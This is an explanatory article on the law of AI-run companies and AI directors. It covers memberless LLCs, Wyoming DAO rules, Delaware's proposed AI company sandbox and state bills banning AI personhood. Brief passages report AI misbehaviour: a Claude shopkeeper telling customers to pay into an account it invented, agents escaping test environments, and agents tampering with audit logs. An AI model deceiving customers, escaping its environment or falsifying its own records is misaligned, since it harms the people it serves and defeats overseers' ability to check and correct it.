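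Bayern's proposal is to remove the members as well. It has four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC will act as a particular piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC whatever equipment and intellectual property the software needs.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving an LLC with no members.

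The LLC is already a legal person, and the agreement gives legal effect to the software's output. The software can therefore in practice buy a house, sign a contract or bring a lawsuit in the LLC's name without becoming a legal person itself. Bayern calls this a very close surrogate for legal personhood.

The software would not need to be very advanced. Bayern's 2014 example is a program that runs a network of vending machines. It pays people to install and fill the machines, checks that they have done so and sends the money in bitcoin, which works without a bank account. Lawsuits are harder for a program to handle, and a company that ignores one can lose by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could hire a lawyer in advance, with authority only to defend the LLC.

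The first three steps are fairly conventional. The fourth is disputed because LLC statutes are generally written for companies with owners. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a template that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members.

Bayern answers that the 90-day rule is only a default. The Act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and this one is not on the list. The founder could therefore write an agreement under which the LLC continues indefinitely. An official comment on the 2013 version supports this reading, describing all the Act's grounds for dissolution as defaults except dissolution by a court or state administrators.

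The rule probably exists to cover ordinary gaps in ownership, such as Bayern's example of a family LLC whose last member dies and whose children have thirty days to decide whether to join. A company that nobody will ever own is a very different case, even if the wording permits both.

### Would a court accept it?

The lawyer Matthew Scherer thinks an AI system cannot run a company without being a director. According to Bayern, one of Scherer's objections in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) is that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC. New York, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and other statutes require members or managers to run it. Scherer also expects courts to reject the result as absurd, even if a literal reading of the statutes allows it.

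Bayern's reply on the definitions is fairly strong, because legislators had evidently thought about companies without members. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute provides for an LLC that temporarily has no members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default deadline for finding a new member after the last one leaves.

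They had mostly thought about temporary ones, however. Some of these provisions serve "shelf" companies, which a lawyer registers in advance and keeps until a client needs one. Bayern concedes that existing uses are more limited than the one he proposes. A judge could accept a gap of months but reject a permanent one. LoPucki agrees with Bayern that software can control a company, but calls Bayern's reading of both the New York statute and the uniform Act "questionable".

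Bayern responds to the charge of absurdity by considering what a court would do. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours discover the arrangement eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. If a judge dissolved the LLC, it would be unclear who should get the house or what wrong the neighbours could claim. An online business might have made millions of transactions by then, and a court would not want to undo them.

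The example is less persuasive if a creditor or regulator sues, since either would have a definite loss or breach to complain about. But they would not need to prove that the LLC was invalid. They could sue it like any other company, and Bayern accepts that the state could still regulate or dissolve it.

Even after dissolution, the LLC would continue to exist during a period of winding up, in which it pays its debts and sells its assets. This can take years, and people who are not members can manage it. Bayern argues that software could control the company during this period too, at least in order to close it down.

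### Keeping members who cannot interfere

Bayern also offers two alternatives in case a court insists that an LLC have members. In the first, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each LLC then has a member, so the 90-day rule does not apply. LoPucki thinks this version probably works in all or nearly all US states.

The second alternative keeps human members but makes it almost impossible for them to act. Bayern imagines an LLC that pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members. Its operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new business decision or any change to the agreement. In return for another small payment, twenty members have promised to vote against everything. At most 980 can then vote in favour, so no proposal can pass, though eleven such promises would have been enough.

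In a more realistic version, four human members all support the project and agree that only a unanimous vote can override the software, so any one of them can stop the other three from intervening. Some statutes let a court dissolve a deadlocked LLC if a member asks, though Bayern notes that courts rarely do so and that the members could promise in advance not to ask.

These methods would need to work in only one state. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the place where a company is registered to questions about its internal management. A founder could therefore register the LLC in the most permissive state and do business in the others. Bayern said in Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021) that such structures "already work today". He was describing what the law allows, and he cited no court decision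 upholding one.

### Wyoming's law on management by algorithm

Wyoming has legislated directly on companies managed by software. Its law covers decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members typically vote and hold assets through a blockchain, a shared digital record that no central authority keeps. DAOs rely on smart contracts, programs that don't have to use AI and that carry out an agreement automatically when set conditions are met. For example, a smart contract might release money once enough members have voted for a project.

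Wyoming's original 2021 law let a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) choose to be "algorithmically managed", which meant that the smart contract alone managed it. The legislature removed that option a year later, as an article in the National Law Review explains. The current law, Wyoming Statutes *§ 17-31-109*, gives management of a DAO to its "members or the members and any applicable smart contracts". It must also be possible to update or modify every smart contract the DAO uses.

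Software can still do much of a company's management. The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments*, a staff summary of a 2023 act, describes DAOs as companies that algorithms can manage "in whole or in part". But a DAO's members now always share the legal power to manage it.

The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) also added grounds for dissolving a DAO, including when all its members have withdrawn, which is the last step of Bayern's method, and when it is no longer under the control of at least one natural person. Any interested party can ask a court to dissolve the DAO, and the court must do so if it finds that a statutory ground exists. This gives a clearer answer to Bayern's question about who could sue the robot homeowner, although a judge would still have to decide whether a neighbour was an "interested party".

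These rules apply only to DAOs, which in Wyoming are a special kind of LLC. A founder who wanted no human in control could instead register an ordinary LLC and rely on Bayern's reading of the general statute. The stricter law therefore mainly binds people who choose to tell the state that software will help manage their company.

Other states have been cautious in different ways. Vermont lets one type of LLC use blockchain technology for all or part of its governance, according to Bayern. Tennessee's law refers only to decentralised organisations, without the word "autonomous". In 2024 Wyoming also created a separate, non-LLC legal form for DAOs, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Wyoming continues its nation leading crusade into crypto* (2024).

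### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki agrees with Bayern that software can control a company without humans, and finds this alarming. LoPucki's term "algorithmic entity" means a company in which a program makes the decisions without human participation and the program's creator can no longer change it. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, because they are harder to catch than people and impossible to punish.

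A program could commit a crime without a company, for example by encrypting a hospital's files and collecting a ransom in bitcoin. But without a legal identity, it could not easily spend the money on an office lease, open a bank account or sue a supplier who cheated it. Pretending to be a human would be fraud, and somebody might expose it. A company gives the program a lawful identity and can send a different employee to each meeting without arousing suspicion.

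Bayern thinks this adds little to the danger, because a program can already do nearly all these things with the help of one willing person or company. LoPucki argues that removing the human matters for three reasons. A human accomplice will usually refuse to go beyond some point. The state can threaten the accomplice with prison. And software can copy itself into a new company within hours, whereas a human criminal has to recruit and trust someone else.

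The point about prison is the most convincing, because it holds even if the software is no more ruthless than a person. The other two points depend more on how people build and use the system. LoPucki cites no crime by an algorithmic entity, so the prediction that such entities would succeed at crime remains untested.

The founder of such a company may still be liable because, as Bayern points out, limited liability does not excuse people from their own wrongs. A founder who released a dangerous system could be sued for negligence. Criminal liability is harder to establish. LoPucki doubts that prosecutors could prove a founder intended fraud if the founder told the software only to maximise profit and the software committed fraud to do so.

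LoPucki's other concern is that governments compete to register companies. In the mid-2000s, company fees and taxes supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. A state that banned algorithmic control would lose business to states that did not, and existing companies could move. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of adopting a ban. If a program had a copy in each, one copy would survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one jurisdiction would not adopt a ban.

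Enforcing a ban would also require finding out who or what controls a company. LoPucki describes an experiment, published in 2011, in which the political scientist J.C. Sharman asked 54 firms in 22 countries to set up a company for a fictitious consultancy without certified proof of identity. Seventeen were willing. One arranged a Nevada corporation with a nominee director and nominee shareholders, and a large American bank opened an account for it after seeing a scan of a driving licence with an old address.

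Some countries have tightened their rules since then. Britain, for example, checks directors' identities, but these checks would not expose a nominee who took instructions from software.

LoPucki fears that companies will hide software from the authorities, whereas *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", to make AI agents easier to identify. AI systems would run the A-corp, but humans would own it, unlike Bayern's memberless LLC, which has no human owners. Human ownership would make it easier to trace an agent's actions to the people behind it.

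By September 2026, four American states had enacted laws against AI personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that none of these laws addresses whether something that is not a person may run a company.

### What people have tried

BA 230 Corporation is the closest documented example of a registered company without a human board, but LoPucki created it to test a statute rather than to let software run a business. No memberless LLC controlled by an AI system is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none exists, because operating agreements are private and a registry may have no reason to ask who makes a company's decisions.

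The best-known experiment used none of these legal devices. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold goods below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For a time, the model also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

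The shop did better in a second phase later that year, with newer models, better tools and a second AI system as chief executive. The software still missed legal problems. It was ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for later delivery until a member of staff pointed out that the United States has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

The shopkeeper and its AI chief executive had titles but held no legal office. The law ordinarily treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, so the businesses operating the shop would have been legally responsible for the shop's contracts, including one for onions.

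## Should company law allow AI directors?

In 2013, a year before VITAL made the news, the American law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson criticized the natural-person requirement, arguing that shareholders should be free to elect a firm as their board. Their argument does not rely on AI, so it shows which parts of the requirement are hard to defend even if nobody wants a software director.

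### Electing a firm as the board

*Boards-R-Us* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2013) argues that managers dominate boards mainly because individual directors are weak and know less about the business than the managers do. It proposes a "board service provider", a firm that would do the whole board's work. Such a firm could employ its own analysts and spread the cost over many clients. A provider elected by the lock company might send an accountant to question the annual accounts and an engineer to question the closure of the workshop.

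They also expected providers to be more accountable. Conversable Economist's *Outsource corporate boards* (2014) notes that a provider might worry more about its reputation than an individual director does. Bainbridge's *Boards-R-Us* adds that courts may be more willing to hold a firm liable than individual directors, who are amateurs "without deep pockets" facing enormous claims. A judge may hesitate to bankrupt a retired executive over one careless vote, but a firm could insure itself and include the premium in its fee.

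The legal change would be small. Delaware would abolish its natural-person requirement, boards would still consist of humans by default, and a company could change its founding document to allow a provider. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Replacing the Board*, Henderson said that "no one is defending the natural person rule".

Critics of the plan later objected that board membership is not essentially a service that a company can buy. In Britain, corporate directors hid the people in charge and, in Paycheck's case, shielded Michael Holland from liability, which is another reason for caution. A provider with a valuable reputation and plenty of capital would be very different from Paycheck, but simply repealing the natural-person requirement would let both serve as directors.

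Henderson answered worries about boards without people by saying that providers would consist of humans, "just like the current board", which does not support the case for AI directors. The two professors give good reasons why a director need not be an individual, but no reason why a board could do without humans. Their proposal does suggest who might pay if software did the work, namely a firm that supplied the AI director and backed it with its own capital.

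### Why require a human?

A human's ability to pay damages, a common reason for requiring human directors, matters less than it seems. Few individuals could cover a large company's losses, and Delaware already lets corporations excuse their directors from paying for carelessness. An insurer or a dedicated fund could compensate the company for an AI director's mistakes at least as well, provided the law made somebody pay for it.

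Deterrence is harder to replace, because software has no career or liberty to lose. Critics of AI-run companies add that human executives have a conscience, Fasken reports. Designers may not be able to remove the need for deterrence by making software obey the law. A background paper by executives of Norm Ai, which encodes law into AI systems and supports AI-run companies, concedes that the behaviour of AI agents "may not be fully predictable", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. The law could instead threaten penalties for the people who supply and configure an AI director, which would require a responsible human somewhere, though not necessarily in every board seat.

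Disqualification would be hard to apply to AI directors. A court would have to decide whether a ban covered one copy of the model, every copy, or the next version too. Banning one copy would achieve nothing, because the supplier could start another. Banning every copy might remove directors from hundreds of boards where nothing had gone wrong.

Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, which administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, raises the same problem at the appointment stage. She told Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, that nobody can vouch that a bot is "fit and proper" to sit on a board. Software is easier to vet than a person in one respect, because a regulator could test it in a thousand trial meetings before approving it. That would be more like licensing a medicine than checking a director's character, and no company law now provides for it.

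McEnteggart thinks AI has an advantage in judgment because it "removes emotion, stress, and bias". Mark Freebairn, a head-hunter for boards, doubts that it is so impartial and asks how anyone could test whether an algorithm's answer is right. Directors must also act in good faith, which depends on what they actually believed. Human directors can be hard to read too, but a court can question them under oath and punish them for lying, which gives them a reason to explain themselves truthfully.

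Finally, a board is supposed to reach decisions by discussion among equals, and AI can improve that discussion. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) describes a study at the Austrian company Giesswein, where researchers brought AI into executive meetings. The AI was most useful when it interrupted habits of thought and slowed decisions down enough for people to reflect. Its usefulness also depended on people being prepared to challenge it. Freebairn fears that directors who rely on a tool they barely understand will fall into a new kind of groupthink.

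An AI director would not be equal to the human directors, because it would have the same vote but share none of the consequences. If a company gave two seats to copies of one model, it might also be counting one opinion twice.

Of these reasons, the need for compensation is the easiest to meet without a human director. Deterrence and honest explanation are much harder to provide without one, which supports having identifiable humans answer for each decision. These two needs do not show that every director must be human, so some reformers propose mixed boards.

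### The proposals for AI directors

Daeenabi (2025), in *Beyond Human Oversight*, proposes that American corporation laws let companies choose to have AI directors, in addition to human and corporate ones. Daeenabi argues that AI directors could do useful things that humans cannot, that the usual justifications for the natural-person requirement fail, and that the reform would suit American ideals such as freedom of contract.

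The last reason is strongest for shareholders, who can refuse to adopt the option or sell their shares. It is weaker for a supplier who is owed money, and it doesn't apply to a cyclist hit by the company's van, because neither chose the company's directors.

Deleting the word "natural" from Delaware's statute would allow companies, but not AI systems, to serve as directors. To admit AI systems, the legislature would have to name them expressly and decide who owed the duties attached to their seats. Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?* calls India's bar on AI directors "structural, not technical" for similar reasons. It describes a director as someone who owes fiduciary duties and can face civil and criminal liability for breaching them.

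India's securities regulator already holds the firms it supervises "solely responsible" for the output of their AI tools. Making companies responsible for their AI directors in the same way would work badly, because directors owe their duties to the company. If the company were also responsible for its AI director's breaches, it would have to sue itself. The claim would have to be against someone else, such as the supplier or an insurer.

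*Codifying Command* (Kelley, 2026) argues that AI systems should sit beside human directors with full voting power. Such a board would always have humans to sue, but nobody would answer for the AI system's vote when it decided the matter. If six humans split evenly and the AI system breaks the tie, the three who agreed with it answer only for their own votes, and the three who disagreed have done nothing wrong.

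Kelley also suggests three ways to get some of the benefit before the law changes. None would clearly work in Delaware:

- A human director could give the AI system a power of attorney. But directors may not hand over their judgment.
- An AI system could act through a company, or "wrapper". In Delaware the wrapper could not take a board seat, so it would have to replace the whole board, as in LoPucki's test filing.
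- The company could amend its bylaws to delegate decisions to AI. Bylaws cannot override the statute, and the directors would keep their duties.

Martin Petrin, a company law scholar, argued in 2019 that AI could eventually take over all the work of boards and managers, with a single program replacing the separate people on a board. Claimants would then have no human directors to sue and would have to bring their claims against the company or whoever supplied and ran the program.

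*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article in the *Northwestern University Law Review*, considers giving AI legal personhood so that it could serve as a director. It concludes that this would be desirable only if AI created more value as a manager than as a tool. This test applies to all these plans, and it is demanding because a board can already have an AI system read every document and criticise every proposal. Reading faster than humans therefore doesn't justify giving AI a vote, and reformers need to identify a benefit that only a vote can add.

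### Would an AI director be more independent?

The best candidate is independence. Managers can ignore an adviser, but they cannot ignore a director's vote.

Oxford Law Blogs (2026) published a version of this argument in May. Independent directors rarely reach the board without the managers' approval and tend to belong to the same social circles, so the post concludes that their independence is "legally certified but sociologically impossible". ECGI's *AI directors and the independence illusion* makes the same case and argues that stricter definitions of independence will not solve the problem because it is structural. An AI director has no friendships with other board members and does not seek seats on other boards.

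Somebody would still have to choose an AI director. The company law scholars Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche argued in 2020 that technology does not remove conflicts of interest within a company, because the people who select and control the technology have interests of their own. They called the habit of comparing perfect machines with fallible humans the "tech nirvana fallacy".

If being chosen by managers makes human directors dependent on them, it should make AI directors even more dependent. Whoever controls the software's instructions, data and updates might be able to change its output between meetings, whereas managers who choose a friendly human director cannot rewrite that person's opinions. SKAI had this problem because the fund that set it up was also the one whose managers it was supposed to check.

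Birchall reports a conversation that suggests some managers have noticed the opportunity. The head of Diligent, which makes software for boards, described its new board bot to a chief executive, who offered to replace a couple of directors with AI "immediately". The remark was partly a joke, with the stated aim of making the directors nervous, but directors are supposed to put that kind of pressure on chief executives.

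A law could reduce managers' influence over an AI director by having shareholders or an outside body choose the system and by locking managers out of its settings. A majority shareholder might then control it instead, and managers would still supply most of its information. With strong enough rules on control, an AI director might be more independent than many human directors. But that independence would come mostly from the rules, which could protect an AI adviser just as well. The company could require the adviser's unedited report to go to every director and shareholder, without giving the adviser a vote.

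### Can AI systems do a board's work?

Researchers at the business school INSEAD and Wharton's Mack Institute had human and AI boards deliberate on the same business case. The AI board was a multi-agent simulation, in which several AI programs discussed the case with one another. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, an article on the experiment, argues that language models can often give better-informed advice than overstretched part-time directors.

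The lead researchers do not conclude that companies should replace their boards with AI. According to the IoD's *Aye robot your new colleagues might be more firmware than flesh*, one of them, Shekshnia, sees AI mainly as a help to human directors, for example in digesting the long document packs they receive before meetings. *AI and Corporate Governance*, an INSEAD working paper, argues that AI could finally let boards do the job the law intended for them.

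An earlier experiment has more detailed figures but tested a chief executive's job. In 2024, University of Cambridge researchers had 344 people, students at Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank, run a simulated car company. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the same game. Players tried to raise the company's market value without being dismissed by a virtual board, and each round offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. Entrepreneur reports that GPT-4o did better than the humans on most measures, but it responded badly to shocks such as a pandemic, and the virtual board dismissed it sooner.

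GPT-4o is now an old model, so its trouble with shocks is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The limits of the method have changed less. In a simulation, everyone works from material that the researchers prepared, whereas a real board may have to discover that a manager has left something out. Unlike participants in a case discussion, real directors live with the consequences of their decisions for years and may have to dismiss a chief executive they like. Even a perfect score would not settle who should pay when the AI director is wrong.

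*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, an experimental San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. An AI agent called Luna decides what to stock and what to charge, and hires the staff. The shop is a tougher test than a simulation because its customers and employees are real, but it tests management, whereas a board's main task would be to judge whether Luna was managing well.

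Surveys show executives' enthusiasm for AI more than they show its ability. In a poll of 500 chief executives, cited in the INSEAD and Wharton article, 94% thought AI could give better advice than at least one of their directors. Outperforming a single director is a weak test, and boards supervise the chief executives who were polled. Bana and Julka cite a study by the software company SAP in which about 74% of executives had more confidence in business advice from AI than in advice from colleagues or friends. Such confidence could make directors less likely to challenge an AI colleague.

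Pippa Begg, whose company Board Intelligence sells AI software for boards, expects AI to join meetings and tell directors when it disagrees. But she told Birchall that giving it a formal legal vote would be "a dangerous leap".

The evidence so far supports using AI to advise boards much more strongly than it supports making AI a director. An AI adviser can provide nearly all the benefits that researchers have found. If the AI could also vote, no one would be accountable for its vote, and its promised independence would depend on who controls the software. A legislature that still wanted to experiment could require a well-funded supplier to accept a director's liabilities and bar managers from accessing the system's settings. None of the proposals for AI directors has yet become law.

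### What became of Delaware's sandbox

Delaware set out in 2025 to test AI agents in corporate governance. A joint resolution directed the state's AI commission to work with the Secretary of State on a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which businesses can get temporary exemptions from some rules. The House passed the resolution on 26 June and the Senate passed it on 30 June, according to the Delaware General Assembly's *HJR 7* (2025). Governor Matt Meyer signed it on 23 July.

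The commission was supposed to draft legislation by January 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez said at a commission meeting that officials had "way more questions than any kind of answer", Government Technology reported. In December the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) was still working towards a draft, which appeared in June 2026. Nobody had introduced it in the legislature by 19 November.

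The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create a separate type of business, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), managed by an AI agent and owned by a single person or entity called the member. It would leave section 141(b) unchanged and would not create AI directors.

The draft covers liability in more detail than the academic proposals. The member must put in enough cash for the AIC to pay its debts and keep a minimum reserve set by the Secretary of State. If the money runs low, the member must add more, and creditors can enforce this duty. Otherwise the member is generally not liable for the AIC's debts. Exceptions include using the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, and letting it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

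Because it is difficult to prove what software knew or meant, the draft also presumes that the AIC knows any fact its AI agent holds or can work out, and that the agent intended the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions. If an AIC sold padlocks and its agent had a test report showing that they sprang open, a court would start by presuming that the company knew about the defect. Fasken says it is uncertain how these presumptions would work in practice.

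Only the member expressly owes the AIC fiduciary duties, and these may be hard to enforce. Under the draft, only the member can sue in the AIC's name to enforce its rights, so while the business is running, a disloyal member would have to sue itself. The member also would not be human at the start, because only companies and other organisations can apply to join the sandbox and the applicant becomes the member. A corporation that applied would have a human board, but an LLC might not.

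Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay defend the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). Nay is the chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads the state's partnership with industry. He and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law allows it, and that without a lawful form they will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. An AIC would at least give an injured party something to sue.

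Critics call this a false choice, because ordinary companies can already use AI agents and be held responsible for them. The law professor David Hoffman said the plan "seems like a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state wanted to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it. But the draft's main author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that participants would join for the chance to test an autonomous business with a liability shield.

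Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that the proposal had "no overarching regulatory plan" for the harm AI-governed companies might cause. Bruner hopes the committee that admits applicants will keep out dangerous businesses, which it could do, but the draft itself excludes only banking. Asked about a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz conceded the point but doubted any company would try it.

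On a literal reading, the draft protects consumers, because an AIC may test its business only with other organisations. It protects bystanders less. If an AIC's delivery robot hit a cyclist, the cyclist could claim against the AIC, but the damage could easily exceed the AIC's assets, and the member would usually keep limited liability if the AIC had met the capital requirements at the time.

News of AI agents escaping from test environments has made some legislators more cautious. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the sandbox subcommittee, answers that those were technical sandboxes and that Delaware's is a legal one: "The difference is like a firewall and a fire code." The distinction is correct, but enforcing the rules of a legal sandbox depends on inspectors finding out what happened. Under the draft, the AI manager documents its own actions, and Fasken cites reports of AI agents tampering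 with audit logs.

On 26 October James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer to request documents about the plan, TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports. Comer fears that the AIC could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Petrin would prefer a federal framework, which could prevent states from competing to offer companies better terms, *« Aucun humain aux commandes »* reports. Delaware has a financial motive. Company taxes and fees supply about a third of its revenue, each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said a new type of company could be "a huge benefit" to the state's revenues.

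Legislators might have to renew the law or let it lapse before they could read the final report on the trial, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise them "a full record" for deciding what to do next. The law would expire 36 months after enactment. The sandbox could start up to six months after enactment and would last 30 months, and the committee would then have another six months to publish its report. The public would have even less information, because the records that companies submit to the sandbox would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law.

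## What would bills that bar AI systems from company office change?

Delaware is considering a type of company that an AI agent would manage, but legislators in other states want to deny AI systems any legal status. According to AI Frontiers, legislators in 12 states have introduced AI exclusion bills since 2022. These bills declare that AI systems cannot be legal persons. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such bills, but none of the four laws mentions directors or officers. Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would also bar AI systems from company office, but none has become law.

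### The four laws in force

Idaho's 2022 law was mainly about animals and nature. According to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told one committee that the farming industry had raised the issue, and warned another about an orangutan with legal rights and a planned robot brothel in Texas. The first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", terms that might have included humans and companies. Six days later, Nichols presented a version that narrowed "animals" to nonhuman animals and protected the companies that Idaho already recognised.

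Utah's law is more thorough. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual, or of "a person other than an individual". This rules out giving AI a legal status like a human's or a company's. The ban binds courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature itself, although a later legislature could repeal it. Liebman notes that a trial court dismissed a constitutional challenge in May 2025 because it considered the dispute unsuitable for a court to decide.

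North Dakota and Tennessee changed only the definition of "person" in their statutes. North Dakota's original bill would have prohibited personhood for AI systems and corporations, but legislators replaced it with a definition. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* now excludes "artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object" from the term. Tennessee's law, which dates from April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine", according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *HB 849* (2025). AI Frontiers describes all four laws as bans on AI personhood, but Liebman treats North Dakota's as a rule for reading statutes, and that description also fits Tennessee's.

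These laws change little where a company statute already requires human directors, but they matter more where it requires only a "person". The argument that California might allow a "President AI" depends on a definition that lists what "person" includes but not what it excludes. The definition in the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 849* also lists what the word includes, but it expressly excludes AI, so the same argument would fail there.

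A company remains a person in all four states, even if software makes its decisions. In a 2024 article that Liebman cites, Linda Halsey argued that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" that AI operates. The conflict seems to be more one of principle than of law, because Idaho denies personhood to the software but not to the corporation.

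### The bills that name company offices

Ohio state representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced House Bill 469 in September 2025. As of July 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' official page for the bill, *House Bill 469*, listed three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and no vote. TechNet, which represents technology companies, testified against the bill, and the Alliance for Secure AI testified in favour. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the legislature's two-year session ends in December 2026.

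Missouri's bills did not pass. A House committee merged HB 1769 with a similar bill, HB 1746, and approved the result by 10 votes to 0, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*. The legislation tracker Ungovr reports that the merged bill died when the legislature adjourned in 2026. Government Technology reported during the session that the Senate version, SB 859, had not received a hearing, and that only one of the eight Senate bills on AI had.

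Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 959 would have barred AI systems from being corporate officers or directors, the radio station MIX 108 reported. The bill had one public hearing, in February 2026, and the Wisconsin Legislature's record, *Assembly Bill 959* (2026), lists no vote. Its Senate companion failed.

Oklahoma came closer to enacting a bill, though its bill deals with personhood, not company posts. The state's House voted 94 to 2 for it in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. The bill was still awaiting another floor vote in late April, and Oklahoma was not among the states with an enacted law in September.

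### What the Ohio text covers

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines a "person" as a natural person or any entity with legal personhood under state law, but excludes AI systems. Companies therefore remain persons. The bill defines AI broadly, covering software that can imitate human thinking, such as problem solving, including programs that follow fixed rules. A smart contract that manages a DAO might count, even if it does not learn.

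Under the provision on company office, an AI system may not be designated or appointed as, or serve as, an officer, director or manager, or in a "similar role", in any corporation, partnership or other legal entity, including LLCs and charities. Any purported appointment is "void and has no legal effect". Missouri's bills used the same words.

| | Delaware, section 141(b) | Ohio, HB 469 |
|---|---|---|
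| Who is shut out | Companies and AI systems | AI systems only |
| Posts covered | Seats on the board | Officer, director, manager or similar role |
| Organisations covered | Corporations | Corporations, partnerships and other legal entities |
| Must a human hold the post? | Yes, in every seat | No |
| Effect of a forbidden appointment | Not stated | Void |
| Rules on property and harm | None | Several |

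The Ohio bill covers many more posts and organisations than Delaware's rule, but it does not require a human to hold any of those posts. Where other Ohio law allows one company to manage another, the managing company could still let software make all its decisions.

Declaring an AI system's appointment void would probably change little for directors, since a court would very likely reach that result under an ordinary human-director rule. It would change more for officers, whom many statutes do not expressly require to be human. But the bill imposes no fine for appointing one, and it doesn't settle what happens to votes the board has already counted. Because the bill voids only the appointment, a supplier who accepted an order from an AI "chief executive" could still argue that the company had placed the order through its software.

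It is also unclear whether the ban would apply to companies registered outside Ohio. The text refers to "any corporation", but a Delaware company with an AI manager could argue that the internal affairs doctrine prevents Ohio from regulating who runs it.

### Property and liability

Under the bill, an AI system cannot own or control property, including bank accounts and digital assets. Anything it generates or manages belongs to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". The bill does not specify who would own a lock designed by the lock company's AI system if a supplier develops the system, the lock company deploys it and a third firm operates it. The three businesses would probably have to settle that by contract.

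H.B. 469 would make the owner or user who "directed or employed" an AI system responsible for harm it causes. Developers and manufacturers would be liable only for defects or negligence, and the system itself could not be held liable, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, an official summary for legislators (Strohacker, 2025). Owners would also have to keep "proper oversight and control" of any system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failing to supervise it could be negligence.

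An "owner" is usually the company, but the definition includes any natural person who "exercises authority over an AI system". Read literally, that could make a director who chose the system personally responsible to an injured customer. Directors normally owe their duties to the company, so this would be a much bigger change than the ban on AI directors. A court might well refuse to interpret the definition so broadly.

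Ohio's bill is gentler towards parent companies than Missouri's. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", which means setting aside limited liability and making a company's owners pay its debts. The Missouri Senate's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (SB 859) would have let courts do this in three situations, such as when a parent deliberately left an AI subsidiary with too little money to pay for damage. Ohio's bill lists the same three situations but protects the parent unless the claimant proves one of them. However, its next clause forbids using corporate liability protections to evade responsibility for direct harm.

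Missouri's merged House bill, the *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, went further in protecting business. It dropped the provision on parent companies. It also shielded developers and deployers from punitive damages and criminal liability for negligence if they followed a risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The bill kept the ban on AI directors and officers word for word.

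### Which arrangements would the Ohio bill stop?

Suppose the bicycle-lock company is an Ohio corporation, Dana retires, and the directors name the AI system chief executive. Because a chief executive is an officer, the appointment would be void under the bill and the post would be vacant.

The directors could then leave the post vacant and let the system do the same work. A court would have to decide whether the system "serves" in a "similar role". If "similar role" covers anything that does a manager's work, the bill might forbid a program that only plans staff shifts. A court would more likely limit the phrase to recognised posts, because it follows "officer, director, manager" in the text. On that reading, the company could avoid the ban by not giving the software a title.

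The word "designated" might also cover appointments made for publicity. If the companies that appointed Tang Yu and Alicia T. had been Ohio companies, the bill would probably have voided the appointments, though little except the software's title would have changed. The bill would not have affected Lloyds' board assistant.
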